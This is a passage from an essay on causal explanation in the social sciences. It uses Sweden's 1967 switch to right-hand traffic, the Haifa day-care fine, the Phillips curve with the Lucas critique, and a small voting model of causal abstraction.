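Laws and fines can be ambiguous in the way that total cholesterol is, because one rule can affect people in several ways. A more basic objection to treating them as causes is that only people act. Drivers slow down because they see the speed limit sign and worry about a ticket or a child in the road. If a social scientist knew what every driver believed, wanted and did, mentioning the speed limit would seem to add nothing to the causal explanation.

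### Coleman's boat

The objection comes from methodological individualism, the view that social scientists should explain social outcomes by what individuals do. Little (2012), in *Explanatory Autonomy and Coleman's Boat*, discusses a version by the sociologist Pierre Demeulenaere, who argues that social life exists only through the people who live it, so social scientists must explain social facts by those people's actions. Little agrees that society consists of people and their actions but denies that this conclusion about explanation follows, much as Fodor did for economics and physics.

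In 1990 the sociologist James Coleman drew a diagram with two large-scale facts at the top and two facts about individuals below them. Sociologists call it Coleman's boat because of its shape. He used it to examine Max Weber's claim that Protestantism helped to bring about modern capitalism, which it divides into three steps:

1. Protestant teaching changed what individual believers valued.
2. Their new values changed how they worked and traded.
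3. Their actions together produced a capitalist economy.

Another arrow could run straight along the top, from Protestantism to capitalism. Little reads Coleman as ruling this arrow out, so that every explanation has to go down to individuals and back up again. In *Micro, Macro, and Mechanisms*, Ylikoski instead takes Coleman's complaint to be that Weber had not shown how changes in believers' lives added up to a new economic system. That is a reason to doubt one claim about history, but it does not imply that large-scale facts never cause anything.

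The steps along the bottom of the boat come later than the large-scale fact they start from, so they do not show that the top arrow is false either. A driver's decision to brake is a step between the speed limit and the slower traffic, so it does not compete with the speed limit as Kim's simultaneous causes compete with each other.

Exclusion could threaten a law's status as a cause only through the facts that make the law up. Ylikoski uses a fragile glass to distinguish such facts from causes and effects. "How did the glass become fragile?" is a question about its history, whereas "What makes it fragile?" is about its molecular structure. Similarly, a vote in parliament may explain how a law came into force, but what keeps it in force is that police officers, judges and the public know about it and are disposed to enforce or obey it. Those beliefs and dispositions are the law's realisers.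 Whether the law is a useful coarse-grained cause depends on whether different realisers lead to the same outcome, and two well-documented cases differ in this respect.

### Ten minutes in September

Swedes drove on the left under rules that went back to 1734, while the neighbouring countries drove on the right. Most Swedish cars had the steering wheel on the left, so the driver sat next to the verge and had a poor view of oncoming traffic when overtaking. According to Popular Science, 83 percent of voters rejected a change of side in a 1955 referendum, but parliament approved it in 1963 anyway.

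Sweden had 8 million people and 2 million vehicles when it switched to right-hand driving, according to Baldwin's *Sweden Changes to Right-Hand Driving*. Every household received a 32-page pamphlet, and a song telling people to keep right reached number five in the charts. The authorities banned traffic on the Saturday before the change while workers replaced the signs. At 4:50 on the morning of Sunday, 3 September 1967, every driver on the road had to stop, cross to the right-hand side and wait ten minutes before driving on at a lower speed.

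Drivers switched to the right whether or not they supported the change. Popular Science quotes a newspaper report that 43 percent of the population supported right-hand driving that day. Some drivers presumably switched out of respect for the law, and others because they feared the police or a head-on crash.

A simple model shows why the mixture of motives mattered so little. Suppose a share *q* of the other drivers keeps right. Someone who keeps right risks meeting the remaining 1 − *q* head-on, and someone who keeps left risks meeting the share *q*, so a driver who cares only about safety will keep right if *q* is more than 1/2. Now suppose 30 percent of drivers obey any traffic law and 70 percent care only about safety. If the safety-minded drivers expect most others to move over, they will move too, and everybody ends up on the right. The result is the same with 5 percent or 95 percent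 obedient drivers.

This is the pattern that List and Menzies call insensitivity to realisers, applied to a law instead of a monkey's intention. Parliament's change in the law made the difference to which side Swedes drove on, but the exact distribution of drivers' motives did not. Nor did any one driver's motive, because a Swede who had decided on their own to drive on the right in 1966 would have caused a crash without changing which side everyone else drove on.

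The insensitivity has a limit in the model. If the safety-minded drivers had expected only the obedient 30 percent to move, they would have stayed on the left, and the roads would have been lethal. The pamphlets, the traffic ban and the shared ten-minute stop gave everybody good reason to expect others to comply. If Parliament had instead changed the law by printing a notice that few people read, the result would have been very different. The claim therefore passes the test only if it is about a law that everyone knows about and expects others to follow.

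The number of accidents depended much more on how people behaved. Swedish police recorded 157 accidents on the day of the change, far fewer than on a normal day. The safety researcher Missy Rudin-Brown told Popular Science that drivers were ready for one another's mistakes. Sweden had 1,077 road deaths in 1967, compared with 1,313 in 1965, but the yearly total gradually rose again afterwards. Drivers who feel safer tend to go faster and take more risks.

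Sweden also lowered speed limits when it changed sides, so the fall in accidents does not by itself show the effect of the change. The economist Felix Rösel tried to isolate that effect in *The causal effect of wrong-hand drive vehicles on road safety* (2017). He used the synthetic control method, which compares a country with a weighted combination of other countries that resembled it before the change. He estimated that right-hand traffic cut the risk of accidents, injuries and deaths by about 30 percent, and that an earlier change would have saved more than 4,000 lives between 1953 and 1966. The law therefore had a real effect on safety, but the size of that effect at any given time depended on how carefully people drove, which the law did not determine.

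### A fine in Haifa

The realisers mattered a great deal in a case from Haifa, Israel. In *A Fine is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) studied ten private day-care centres there for twenty weeks in 1998. The centres closed at 4 p.m., and a teacher had to stay behind when a parent was late. The contract gave the closing time but not what would happen to late parents.

For four weeks the researchers only counted late arrivals. Then six of the centres, which the researchers had selected at random, posted a notice that parents who came ten or more minutes late would pay 10 shekels per child, about $2.70. The other four centres changed nothing. At the start of week 17, the six centres cancelled the fine without explanation. The weekly counts give these averages for late arrivals per centre per week:

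| Weeks | Six centres with the fine | Four centres without it |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4 (before the fine) | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| 5–8 (first weeks of the fine) | 12.3 | 9.1 |
| 9–16 (rest of the fine) | 18.5 | 9.3 |
| 17–20 (after the fine) | 18.7 | 8.3 |

Lateness more than doubled under the fine, rising in all six centres, and stayed high after the fine ended. Because the groups were selected at random, some other difference between them is unlikely to explain the rise. The difference in lateness between the groups in the first four weeks was not statistically significant.

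Economists would usually expect a fine to reduce lateness, since it makes being late more expensive. Gneezy and Rustichini give several explanations of why lateness increased instead.

One explanation is that the fine showed parents how the owner would react to repeated lateness. Before it, they did not know whether she would exclude the child. Gneezy and Rustichini model this as a game with two equally likely types of owner. A severe owner can expel a child, but a mild one can only charge a fine. Suppose that coming late is worth 30 shekels to a father and losing the place would cost him 5,000. Before the fine, lateness that provokes the owner has an expected cost of 2,500 shekels, so he limits it. An owner who responds with a 10-shekel fine shows that she is mild, and each late pick-up now leaves him 20 shekels better off. He still believes she is mild after she cancels the fine, so he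 has no reason to become punctual again.

Another explanation is that the fine changed what parents thought was decent. Without a fine, they see a teacher who stays late as doing them a favour that they should not abuse. A fine turns her staying into a service with a price, and they may buy as much of it as they like. This explains why lateness rose but not why it stayed high after the fine was removed, so Gneezy and Rustichini have to add a further norm, "Once a commodity, always a commodity". They support the general idea with another experiment, in which volunteers answered fifty questions from an intelligence test. Those paid a tenth of a shekel for each correct answer did worse than those offered no payment per answer.

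Parents may also have influenced one another, much as drivers do. If one child is still there at ten past four, a second late parent causes the teacher almost no extra trouble. A centre could therefore settle into a pattern where nearly everybody is punctual or one where many are late, and the fine may have moved the six centres from the first to the second.

Gneezy and Rustichini conclude that they cannot decide between the information and price explanations from their data. An experimenter could distinguish them by telling parents that the owner can do no more than charge a small fine, without charging one. Lateness should rise if the information mattered, but not if parents need a price before they stop feeling guilty.

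On any of these explanations, "the centre fines late parents" groups together states with different effects. Having to pay 10 shekels discourages lateness, but the fine can also encourage it by reassuring parents that nothing worse will happen and relieving them of guilt. In Haifa the encouragement was stronger. Gneezy and Rustichini expect that a large enough fine would reduce lateness. They also note that many American centres announce a large fee at the start of the year, which increases with the delay, and seem to have few late parents, although nobody had compared the two systems. A fine therefore meets Woodward's minimal condition for causing lateness, but "introduce a fine", like "raise total cholesterol", is not a well-defined macro intervention.

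The Haifa result comes from six centres in one part of one city, so it is uncertain how far it extends to other places. *Is a Fine Still a Price?* instead uses online surveys in which people respond to written scenarios. Surveys are well suited to finding out how people understand a fine, because researchers can change one detail of the scenario at a time. They are less suited to finding out what people will do over several months, because respondents don't actually keep a teacher waiting or gradually learn what an owner will tolerate.

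### Structures that guarantee a result

Several philosophers have tried to explain how social facts can matter if only people act. They used other examples, so the conclusions below about Swedish drivers and Haifa parents are applications of their tests, not claims they made.

Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit set out program explanation in papers of 1990 and 1992. In one of their examples, a sealed flask cracks because the water in it is boiling. One molecule hit the glass hard enough to break a bond, so in their view that molecule's momentum produced the crack. But the temperature of the water ensured that *some* molecule would have enough momentum. Jackson and Pettit say that the temperature "programs" for the crack, much as a computer program ensures that some process in the machine will deliver the result. Likewise, a social structure can ensure that somebody will have a motive to act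 in a certain way.

The Swedish law fits this account well. Given the publicity, it ensured that practically every driver would have some sufficient reason to keep right. A list of the drivers' actual reasons would describe what happened that morning, but it would leave out that other reasons would have had the same result. The Haifa fine fits less well. The fact that the centre fines late parents does not ensure that they will have a reason to be late or a reason to be punctual. A more detailed fact may do so, such as that the centre introduced a small, fixed fine in the middle of the year, under a contract that had not covered lateness.

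Individualists may find program explanation easy to accept, because Jackson and Pettit treat the structure as relevant to the outcome but hold that only its realiser produces it. Interventionists see no need to concede this. Without the change in the law, Swedes would have gone on driving on the left, and on Woodward's account this is enough to make the law a cause. The choice between causation as production and causation as dependence matters here as it did for Ruth's raised arm.

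Christian List and Kai Spiekermann (2013) used insensitivity to realisers to decide when social scientists need explanations that cite social facts instead of individuals. They accept that individual attitudes and behaviour underlie all political outcomes. But they call for a higher-level explanation when many combinations of attitudes and behaviour could realise the same social property, and the property's relation to the effect holds across them. If the relation does not hold across them, they allow an individualistic explanation.

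By this standard, the law explains which side of the road people drive on, but "the law" alone does not explain the number of accidents, and "a fine" alone does not explain the lateness in Haifa. When a coarse variable fails the test, the explanation need not go all the way down to individuals, because the test compares that variable with its realisers and there are usually other variables in between. If the wording, size and timing of a fine settle how parents will understand it, a more detailed description of the fine may be enough.

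"Need" is also too strong, because List and Spiekermann's argument shows only that the law is enough to explain which side Swedes chose. To show that a record of what all 2 million drivers expected of one another would explain it worse, they would have to add List and Menzies's claim that an overly specific cause is no cause at all.

### Constraints

Ross, who defended citing smoking as a cause rather than its separate ingredients, takes up social causes in a later paper, *What is social structural explanation?* (2023). She borrows an example from the philosopher Sally Haslanger. Jason has a factory job that starts at six in the morning. When the city cancels the only early bus, he can't get to work and loses his job. He wanted to go, so his choices don't seem to explain the loss. Ross describes the bus service and Jason's decisions as interacting causes, like the battery and switch of a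 torch, because the effect of each depends on the state of the other. Jason's decision determines whether he gets to work only if the bus runs.

Ross thinks the bus service has a special status because it is a causal constraint, which has four features beyond those of an ordinary cause. A constraint limits which outcomes are possible, and people usually regard it as external to the process it limits. It changes slowly compared with other causes, and it shapes an outcome instead of triggering it. Ross illustrates shaping with Dretske's example of a switch wired to either a light or a bell. Pressing the switch triggers the result, but the wiring determines whether it is light or sound. A constraint is extreme when it leaves one option and strong when it makes some options much harder than others. For someone without a car, living five miles from a fresh-food shop is a strong constraint on what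 they eat.

Ross concentrates on resources and material conditions and leaves open how far the account extends to norms. Right-hand traffic still fits the account as a strong constraint, because a Swede could drive on the left only at great risk. But the law also set the minute at which everyone switched sides, so it triggered the change as well as shaping it.

The Haifa fine fits Ross's account less easily, because it did not take away any of the parents' options. If they understood it as a price, it gave them the new option of paying to be late with a clear conscience. If they understood it as information, they had been constrained by their uncertainty about what an owner might do, and the fine loosened that constraint. The account can therefore describe the case, but only once we know what had been holding parents back. A manager who assumed that the fine was the constraint would have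 wrongly predicted that fewer parents would be late.

It is less clear that constraints deserve more weight in an explanation than the causes they interact with. Jason would have kept his job if the bus had kept running, but he would also have kept it if he had owned a car. On an interventionist account, these two counterfactuals have the same standing. Two of Ross's four features of constraints, being external and being fixed, depend partly on how people look at a situation and over what period. Her stronger argument is that structures control outcomes across whole groups. Restoring the route would help everyone who depends on it, and differences in resources can explain why one group does worse than another with the same preferences.

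### When to look below

Little defends the top arrow of Coleman's boat under two conditions. There must be a plausible account of how people's actions sustain the social cause, and the cause must have reasonably stable effects across its instances. A sociologist with good evidence for both may explain one large-scale fact by another without tracing the route through individuals. Little's example is the claim that poor organisation at the Bhopal chemical plant caused the leak there. This claim explains the leak even if nobody lists what each employee did.

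Some individualists reply that an explanation is unfinished until it reaches people's reasons. The sociologist Raymond Boudon wrote that an explanation that does reach them "is final". Ylikoski thinks this confuses explaining something with justifying a belief about it. If *Y* explains *X*, then *Y* has to be true, but it doesn't have to have been explained itself. Otherwise people's reasons would need explanations too, and nothing would be explained until it had been traced down to fundamental physics. He sees no grounds for exempting reasons, because they also have causes, below the level of conscious thought.

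The fine satisfies Little's condition about people's actions, since it is easy to see how a notice, a manager and a monthly bill sustain it. It fails the condition about stability, so researchers had to ask what parents believed. Ylikoski's general reason for such inquiries is that researchers who know the mechanism can tell under what conditions a relation will hold and how far it will carry over to other cases. Somebody who knows that Haifa's parents responded to reassurance can predict that a fine would work differently where the contract already threatens expulsion. The table of weekly counts alone cannot support that prediction.

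Explanations in terms of individuals still rely on social facts, however. The beliefs that explain the parents' lateness are about an owner, a contract and a fine. Ylikoski points out that opponents of individualism often accuse individualists of relying on such facts without acknowledging them. He therefore rejects the comparison with minds and brains, in which two complete descriptions cover the same thing. In social science, the difference between micro and macro is mostly one of scale, and the smaller unit can be a person, a family or a firm.

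In a chapter of Robertson and Wilson's collection, Harold Kincaid objects that scale and composition do not capture every level that social scientists use. A school consists of classrooms, but it also has policies, buildings and a degree of parental involvement, and none of these is simply a collection of pupils. He also thinks philosophers worry too much about how a whole could affect its own parts. A school's resources in one year can affect a pupil's results in the next, and he sees nothing mysterious in this because the cause comes before the effect.

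Kincaid recommends trusting the statistical models that test such claims over philosophical arguments that the claims cannot be true. Pupils in one school share many influences, so they do not provide independent evidence, and the models must allow for this. The same is true of parents at one day-care centre, and Gneezy and Rustichini's analysis allowed for differences between centres. But a good statistical fit supports claims only about the variable the researchers measured, which in Haifa was a particular notice about a particular fine.

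*Proportionality and Nonreductive Explanations in the Social Sciences* (2026) defends higher-level explanations by appeal to proportionality. That argument works well for the Swedish law, because listing drivers' motives would add detail that made no difference to which side they chose. For the day-care centres, "a fine" is too general by this standard, and the thoughts of each parent are probably too specific. The best candidate is a description of what the notice led parents to believe about the cost, the owner and the teacher. It is still coarse-grained, since many different parents could share those beliefs, but nobody could have identified it before finding out why the fine had failed.

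## Inflation and unemployment: a relation that failed when policy used it

The Haifa fine changed what parents expected of the day-care owner, and lateness stayed high after the fine ended. Policies for a whole economy can also change what people expect. The best-known case begins with *The Relation between Unemployment and the Rate of Change of Money Wage* (Phillips, 1958), which compared British unemployment with the yearly change in wages from 1861 to 1957. Wages rose quickly when unemployment was low, and slowly or not at all when it was high. Phillips suggested that employers outbid one another when few people are looking for work, and that workers resist taking less than the going rate even when jobs are scarce.

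He fitted a curve to the years 1861 to 1913, where *w* is the yearly rise in wages and *U* is unemployment, both in per cent:

*w* = 9.638 × *U*⁻¹·³⁹⁴ − 0.9

On the Phillips curve, wages rise by about 2.8 percent a year when unemployment is 2 percent, hold steady when it is 5.5 percent, and fall by half a percent a year when it is 10 percent. The curve also fitted much later years. Phillips used it to estimate wage growth in 1955 and 1956 from unemployment about seven months earlier, and got 6.8 and 8.0 percent, against actual figures of 6.9 and 7.9. It did badly in 1951, when wages rose by 10.5 percent instead of the predicted 5.2, but the pound had lost value and the Korean War had made imports much more expensive.

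### From a curve to a menu

Economists soon drew similar curves for other countries, usually with prices in place of wages. In 1960 the American economists Paul Samuelson and Robert Solow described theirs as a "menu of choice" between unemployment and price stability. Kevin Hoover, in an article for Econlib, describes the trade-off on a curve fitted to American data for 1961 to 1969. Cutting unemployment from 6 to 5 percent would have added a little more than half a percentage point to inflation, and cutting it from 5 to 4 percent about one and a quarter points.

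Historians disagree about how far economists and governments treated the Phillips curve as a menu of inflation and unemployment rates to choose from. Humphrey (1986) writes that economists widely read the curve as a stable set of options for the authorities. Schwarzer writes in *Samuelson and Solow on the Phillips Curve and the “Menu of Choice”* that Samuelson and Solow did offer a trade-off but doubted that it would last, because a period of rising prices changes people's attitudes and expectations. Forder (2014), in *Macroeconomics and the Phillips Curve Myth*, finds almost no evidence that the idea led governments to choose inflation. A lasting rise in inflation was enough to make the curve fail, whether or not anyone had chosen that rise.

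According to Hoover's Econlib article, American inflation averaged about 2.5 percent in the 1960s and about 7 percent in the 1970s. If there were a stable tradeoff between inflation and unemployment, unemployment should have fallen, but it rose from about 4 percent to above 6 percent.

### What the curve left out

The economists Milton Friedman and Edmund Phelps had argued in the late 1960s that the trade-off could not last. Workers care about what their wages will buy. If prices rise faster than workers expected, firms earn more and want to hire, and workers accept wages that look better than they are. When workers notice, they demand larger raises, and the extra jobs disappear. A small model shows the effect, with all figures in percent:

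inflation = expected inflation + (5 − unemployment)

| Situation | Expected inflation | Actual inflation | Unemployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the policy | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| The government raises inflation by surprise | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| People come to expect the new rate | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| The government brings inflation back down by surprise | 4 | 2 | 7 |

As long as people expect 2 percent inflation, every observation lies on the line "inflation = 7 − unemployment", and policymakers seem able to choose any point on it. Once people expect 4 percent, the line becomes "inflation = 9 − unemployment". To keep unemployment at 3 percent, the government would have to raise inflation two points above expectations each time they caught up, first to 4 percent, then 6, then 8.

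The model explains why unemployment did not stay down, but it can explain why unemployment rose in the 1970s only if the 5 in the equation also changed. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that the rate of unemployment at which inflation holds steady rose from about 5.3 percent in 1950 to a peak of about 6.3 percent in 1978. Economists attribute such changes to factors such as the age of the workforce, union power and oil prices.

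### Lasting is different from causing

In the model, raising inflation from 2 to 4 percent changes unemployment, at least while people expect 2 percent. Inflation therefore passes Woodward's minimal test for being a cause of unemployment. The experience of the 1970s showed that it was a mistake to assume the relation would still hold after people's expectations had changed, but it did not show that the causal claim had been false all along.

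Stability is the degree to which a causal relation still holds when background conditions change. Passing the minimal test requires only one change, in one set of circumstances. Woodward (1997), in *Explanation, Invariance, and Intervention*, shows that a generalisation can also be durable without being causal. "All the coins in my pocket are dimes" stays true whatever the weather, but putting a penny in the pocket does not turn it into a dime. By contrast, the Phillips relation supports some interventions but breaks down easily.

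Woodward holds that even physical laws have limits. Coulomb's law of electric force fails at very short distances, just as an equation for how water and fertiliser affect a plant's height fails if somebody heats the plant to 1,000°C. He thinks the two differ in degree, and that a relation can explain what happens within its range even if nobody knows exactly where the range ends. On this view, the 1960s curve could help to explain unemployment in the 1960s, even though policy makers could not tell from it where it would stop working.

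The direction of causation is a separate problem. Phillips thought that low unemployment pushed up wages, whereas in Friedman's account unexpected inflation lowers unemployment, and the equation fits both accounts. It also matters what raises inflation, just as it mattered what raised total cholesterol, because higher oil prices do not encourage firms to hire the way extra demand does.

### Autonomy

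The menu lacked a property that econometricians called autonomy, an idea Woodward traces to Trygve Haavelmo's work of 1944. Two sets of equations can fit the same data equally well, but the one that would continue to hold under more changes is more autonomous.

Wages and prices provide a simple example. Let *W* be wage growth, *P* price growth, *T* the tightness of the labour market and *M* the rise in import costs. Suppose that workers get raises to cover half of any price increase, and firms pass on half of any wage increase:

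*W* = *T* + ½*P*

*P* = *M* + ½*W*

Solving these gives another pair, which fits past data exactly as well:

*W* = 4/3 *T* + 2/3 *M*

*P* = 2/3 *T* + 4/3 *M*

Suppose the government bans cost-of-living raises. In the first pair, the ban changes only the ½ in the wage equation, which becomes zero. In the second pair, it changes all four numbers, because each combines several mechanisms. The first pair also implies that holding wages down would lower prices, while in the second, wages don't affect prices. If the first pair is right, a statistician who knew only the second could forecast well until the ban but badly after it.

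The line "inflation = 7 − unemployment" has the same fault. The 7 is 5 plus the inflation rate people expect, so a policy that changes expectations changes the 7. The equation "inflation = 5 + expected inflation − unemployment" still holds after that change.

### Lucas's argument

In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), the economist Robert Lucas generalised the point. He argued that the equations in economic models summarise people's decisions, which depend partly on what they expect the government to do, so a change in policy will change the equations. A model can forecast the next few months well and still give no useful comparison of two policies, because the forecast relies on people behaving as they did under the old policy.

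In one of his examples, the size of the response to a surprise depends on policy too. A baker who sees the price of bread rise should bake more if only bread has become dearer, but not if all prices have risen. Lucas assumed that such sellers cannot tell the two apart at once and guess from experience. The share of an unexpected rise that they treat as a real gain is

θ = τ² / (σ² + τ²)

where τ² measures how much individual prices vary relative to one another and σ² measures how unpredictable the general price level is. If the two are equal, the baker treats half of the rise as a real gain. If the government makes the general price level three times as unpredictable, the share falls to a quarter, so a surprise of the same size produces half as much extra output. Writing expected inflation into the equation therefore repairs only part of the problem.

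Lucas found similar effects in investment. By his calculation, a tax credit that firms expect to come and go could stimulate investment about seven times as much as one they expect to be permanent, because firms would hurry to use it. He allowed that economists might still forecast the effects of policy. If a government announces a rule and people understand it, economists can try to estimate how behaviour depends on the rule.

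### Two kinds of stability

Blanchard, Vasilyeva and Lombrozo (2018), in *Stability, Breadth and Guidance*, argue that philosophers have used "stability" for two virtues. A generalisation has more *breadth* than another if it holds in every circumstance where the other does, and in some others. For example, pregnancy can cause a blockage in the lungs by causing blood clots. "Clots cause blockages" is broader than "pregnancy causes blockages", because smoking and birth control pills can cause clots too. A generalisation has more *guidance* than another if it states a condition that the other leaves out. If LDL is the only harmful kind of cholesterol, "high LDL causes heart disease" holds in the same cases as "high cholesterol causes heart disease", but only the first identifies those cases.

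Breadth shows that the outcome would have happened even if circumstances had been somewhat different, while guidance shows which circumstances it depended on. Blanchard and colleagues think that either can contribute to a good explanation, and that well-known accounts of explanation capture only one.

Adding expected inflation to the Phillips relation mainly makes it a better guide to policy. Unexpected inflation lowers unemployment in the same circumstances as before, but the equation now includes the condition that the inflation be unexpected. This is the more useful improvement for a government choosing a policy, because the policy itself may lead people to expect the inflation.

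### The case for microfoundations

Many economists drew a stronger lesson from Lucas, that a model of the whole economy needs microfoundations, meaning it must be derived from the choices of individual people and firms. Hoover (2001), in *Does Macroeconomics Need Microfoundations?*, reconstructs the reasoning. Policy changes people's circumstances but presumably not their tastes or the available technology, which Lucas's followers called the "deep parameters" of the economy. A model built from these parameters should therefore keep working when policy changes. Physicists had likewise derived the gas law from the motion of molecules instead of accepting it as a brute fact.

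Friedman and Phelps's work supports the argument, because they predicted the failure of the simple curve by thinking about what workers and employers would do. But this doesn't show that only relations between individuals are causal. A single worker's habit of accepting a 2 percent raise is no more likely to survive high inflation than the curve was. The improved equation also still relates aggregates, since "expected inflation" averages the guesses of millions of people. Lucas's argument is about which relations last, and relations between individuals can break down too.

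Hoover adds that, in practice, nobody can trace the decisions of everyone in an economy and add them up. He calls this the Cournot problem, after the nineteenth-century economist who stated it. He also points out that deriving the gas law from molecules also requires a statistical assumption about how their velocities are distributed.

### Hoover's defence of aggregates

Hoover argues that aggregates are real because people can use them to change other things. The Federal Reserve moves one aggregate, the real interest rate, to change another, the pattern of interest rates on short and long loans. Hoover borrows this test from the philosopher Ian Hacking, who said of electrons that they are real "if you can spray them". Henschen (2018), in *What is macroeconomic causality?*, likewise defends an interventionist definition of causation between aggregates.

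Individual decisions also depend on aggregates. Parents saving for a child's education have to guess future inflation, so a full description of their choice includes a macroeconomic variable. The philosopher Julian Reiss argues that this undermines Hoover's claim that macroeconomic facts supervene on microeconomic ones. There are several ways to calculate a price index, and parents who use different indexes may save different amounts, so Reiss doubts that the individual facts fix a single set of aggregate facts. Hoover replies that Reiss confuses inflation with the instruments that measure it. On either view, inflation influences what the parents do, which is a problem for attempts to explain the economy without aggregates.

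Most models with microfoundations replace individuals with a "representative agent", a single imaginary household that earns the whole national income and chooses how much the country will consume. In a passage that Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* reprints, Hoover calls such models "just as aggregative" as the older ones they were meant to replace.

Suppose a poor household spends all of any extra income and a rich one spends half. If the government hands out $100, total spending rises by $100 or $50, depending on who gets the money. A representative household that spends three quarters of any extra income would spend $75 in both cases. Its preferences are a coarse-grained variable and, unlike a deep parameter, they will change if a policy changes who receives the income.

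Lucas's own model of the Phillips curve does better, because it has many separate markets and derives the total from what sellers in each can observe. In a doctoral thesis, Fonseca argues against Hoover that the model successfully reduces a macroeconomic principle to microeconomic ones. Within the model, that seems right. But the derivation gives every seller the same response to prices and assumes that differences between markets average out. Whether it explains an actual economy depends on how harmless those assumptions are. That is a question about conditional irrelevance, and the presence of individuals in the model doesn't settle it.

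### Recent estimates

Hoover's Econlib article finds that in American data for 1976 to 2002, inflation fell by about one percentage point a year for each point by which unemployment exceeded 6 percent. Later estimates are mostly smaller. In *The Slope of the Phillips Curve*, Hazell, Herreño, Nakamura and colleagues (2022) compared American states, using the prices of things people buy locally. All the states have the same central bank, so a change in beliefs about its long-run policy should affect them all and drop out of the comparison. They found that unemployment had only a small effect on inflation, even in the early 1980s. They concluded that inflation fell sharply in those years mostly because people came to expect a different monetary policy.

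American consumer prices rose by 9.1 percent in the year to June 2022 and by 3.0 percent in the year to June 2023, yet unemployment was 3.6 percent in both months. No fixed curve relating inflation to unemployment alone can fit both years, and economists have proposed different additions to the relation. Bernanke and Blanchard (2023), in *What Caused the U.S. Pandemic-Era Inflation?*, attribute most of the initial surge to energy and food prices and to shortages of particular goods. They found that a tight labour market had contributed less but that its effects would last longer.

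Benigno and Eggertsson (2023), in *It's Baaack*, argue instead that the Phillips curve bends. When there are more vacancies than unemployed people, as there were in 2022, small changes in demand raise or lower inflation a lot, and inflation can fall with hardly any loss of jobs. If they are right, the small effects that economists measured in years with fewer vacancies per unemployed person were correct for those years but a poor guide to 2022.

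## An election and a neural network: checking a coarse model against a fine one

If we have both a fine model and a coarse model of a system, we can check the coarse one against the fine one by calculation. We can't do this for the Phillips curve, because no complete model of every worker and firm exists. To do the check, we intervene in the fine model and coarsen the result. We then coarsen the same intervention and carry it out in the coarse model. If the two results always match, the coarse model is what computer scientists call a causal abstraction of the fine one.

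*Abstracting Causal Models* (Beckers and Halpern, 2018) gives an example in which 99 people vote for or against a proposition. The campaign can air both, one or neither of two advertisements. The fine model has a variable for each advertisement, each person's vote and the total. The coarse model replaces the 99 votes with totals for three groups of 33, and the overall total with a variable that records only which side won. The members of each group respond to the advertisements in the same way.

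### Two maps and one condition

In a smaller election, five people vote on a motion that needs three votes to pass. On Monday, Ann votes for it and Cat votes against it, whatever happens. Ben votes for it only if the campaign runs its advertisement. On Tuesday, Dan and Eve read Monday's count in the newspaper. Both vote for the motion if it got at least two votes, and against it otherwise.

The coarse model keeps the advertisement, *A* (1 if it runs, 0 if not), and replaces the five votes with Monday's total, *M*, and Tuesday's total, *T*:

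*M* = 1 + *A*

*T* = 2 if *M* is at least 2, and otherwise 0

The motion passes if *M* + *T* is at least 3.

Two maps connect the models. The first, τ (tau), turns fine states into coarse ones, here by adding up each day's votes. If Ann and Cat vote for the motion on Monday and Ben votes against, τ gives *M* = 2. The second, ω (omega), turns fine interventions into coarse ones. It leaves running the advertisement unchanged and turns fixing Monday's three votes at (1, 0, 1) into do(*M* = 2). It does not map fixing Cat's vote alone, because *M* would still depend on the other two votes.

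The coarse model is consistent with the fine one if, for every permitted intervention *i*,

τ(outcome of *i* in the fine model) = outcome of ω(*i*) in the coarse model

This must hold in every background situation, including one where Cat is the persuadable voter and Ben always votes against. Four checks for the original situation are:

| Fine intervention | Votes (Ann, Ben, Cat, Dan, Eve) | Coarsened outcome | Coarse intervention | Outcome in the coarse model |
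|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run the advertisement | 1, 1, 0, 1, 1 | *M* = 2, *T* = 2, passes | do(*A* = 1) | *M* = 2, *T* = 2, passes |
| Don't run it | 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | *M* = 1, *T* = 0, fails | do(*A* = 0) | *M* = 1, *T* = 0, fails |
| Fix Monday's votes at (0, 0, 1) | 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 | *M* = 1, *T* = 0, fails | do(*M* = 1) | *M* = 1, *T* = 0, fails |
| Fix Monday's votes at (0, 1, 1) | 0, 1, 1, 1, 1 | *M* = 2, *T* = 2, passes | do(*M* = 2) | *M* = 2, *T* = 2, passes |

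The other ways of fixing Monday's votes also pass, because Dan and Eve respond only to the count. Setting *M* is therefore a well-defined macro intervention, unlike setting total cholesterol.

### A voter whom others copy

Now suppose that Dan and Eve ignore the newspaper and copy Ann.

| Monday's votes (Ann, Ben, Cat) | *M* | *T* | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 2 | Passes, 3 to 2 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | Fails, 4 to 1 |
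| 0, 1, 1 | 2 | 0 | Fails, 3 to 2 |

Fixing Monday's votes at either (1, 0, 0) or (0, 1, 0) translates into do(*M* = 1), but the motion passes in one case and fails in the other, so no equation for *T* in terms of *M* can be correct for both. The motion can even pass with one vote on Monday and fail with two.

Voters can influence one another without causing this problem. Dan and Eve also depended on Monday's voters when they read the newspaper. If Ben copied Ann in that version, Monday's total would be 2 with or without the advertisement, so the equation for *M* would have to change. But the rule for *T* would still hold, because Dan and Eve would still respond only to the count. The rule for *T* fails only when somebody outside the group responds to a detail that the group's total leaves out.

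The result also depends on which interventions are allowed. If the campaign can only run or withhold the advertisement, Ann votes for the motion either way, so a coarse model with *M* = 1 + *A* and *T* = 2 makes no mistakes. Beckers and Halpern allow only changes to the advertisements in their example with 99 voters, because changing one person's vote has no clear counterpart in the coarse model. If the campaign can also win over individual voters, it needs a finer model, with one variable for Ann and another for the total of Ben and Cat.

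### Tightening the definition

The condition goes back to *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues, 2017), which used total cholesterol as its motivating example. (This Rubenstein is a machine learning researcher, not the philosopher who wrote about proportionality.) The paper defines a coarse model as an exact transformation of a fine one if the two routes lead to the same probabilities for every permitted intervention. Every coarse intervention must also correspond to at least one fine intervention, so that somebody could carry it out.

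Beckers and Halpern show that unrelated models can satisfy this definition. Suppose a model of the weather and a model of a football league each have only one possible background situation and no permitted interventions. A map that sends every state of the weather to the league's one result satisfies the definition, and so does a similar map in the other direction.

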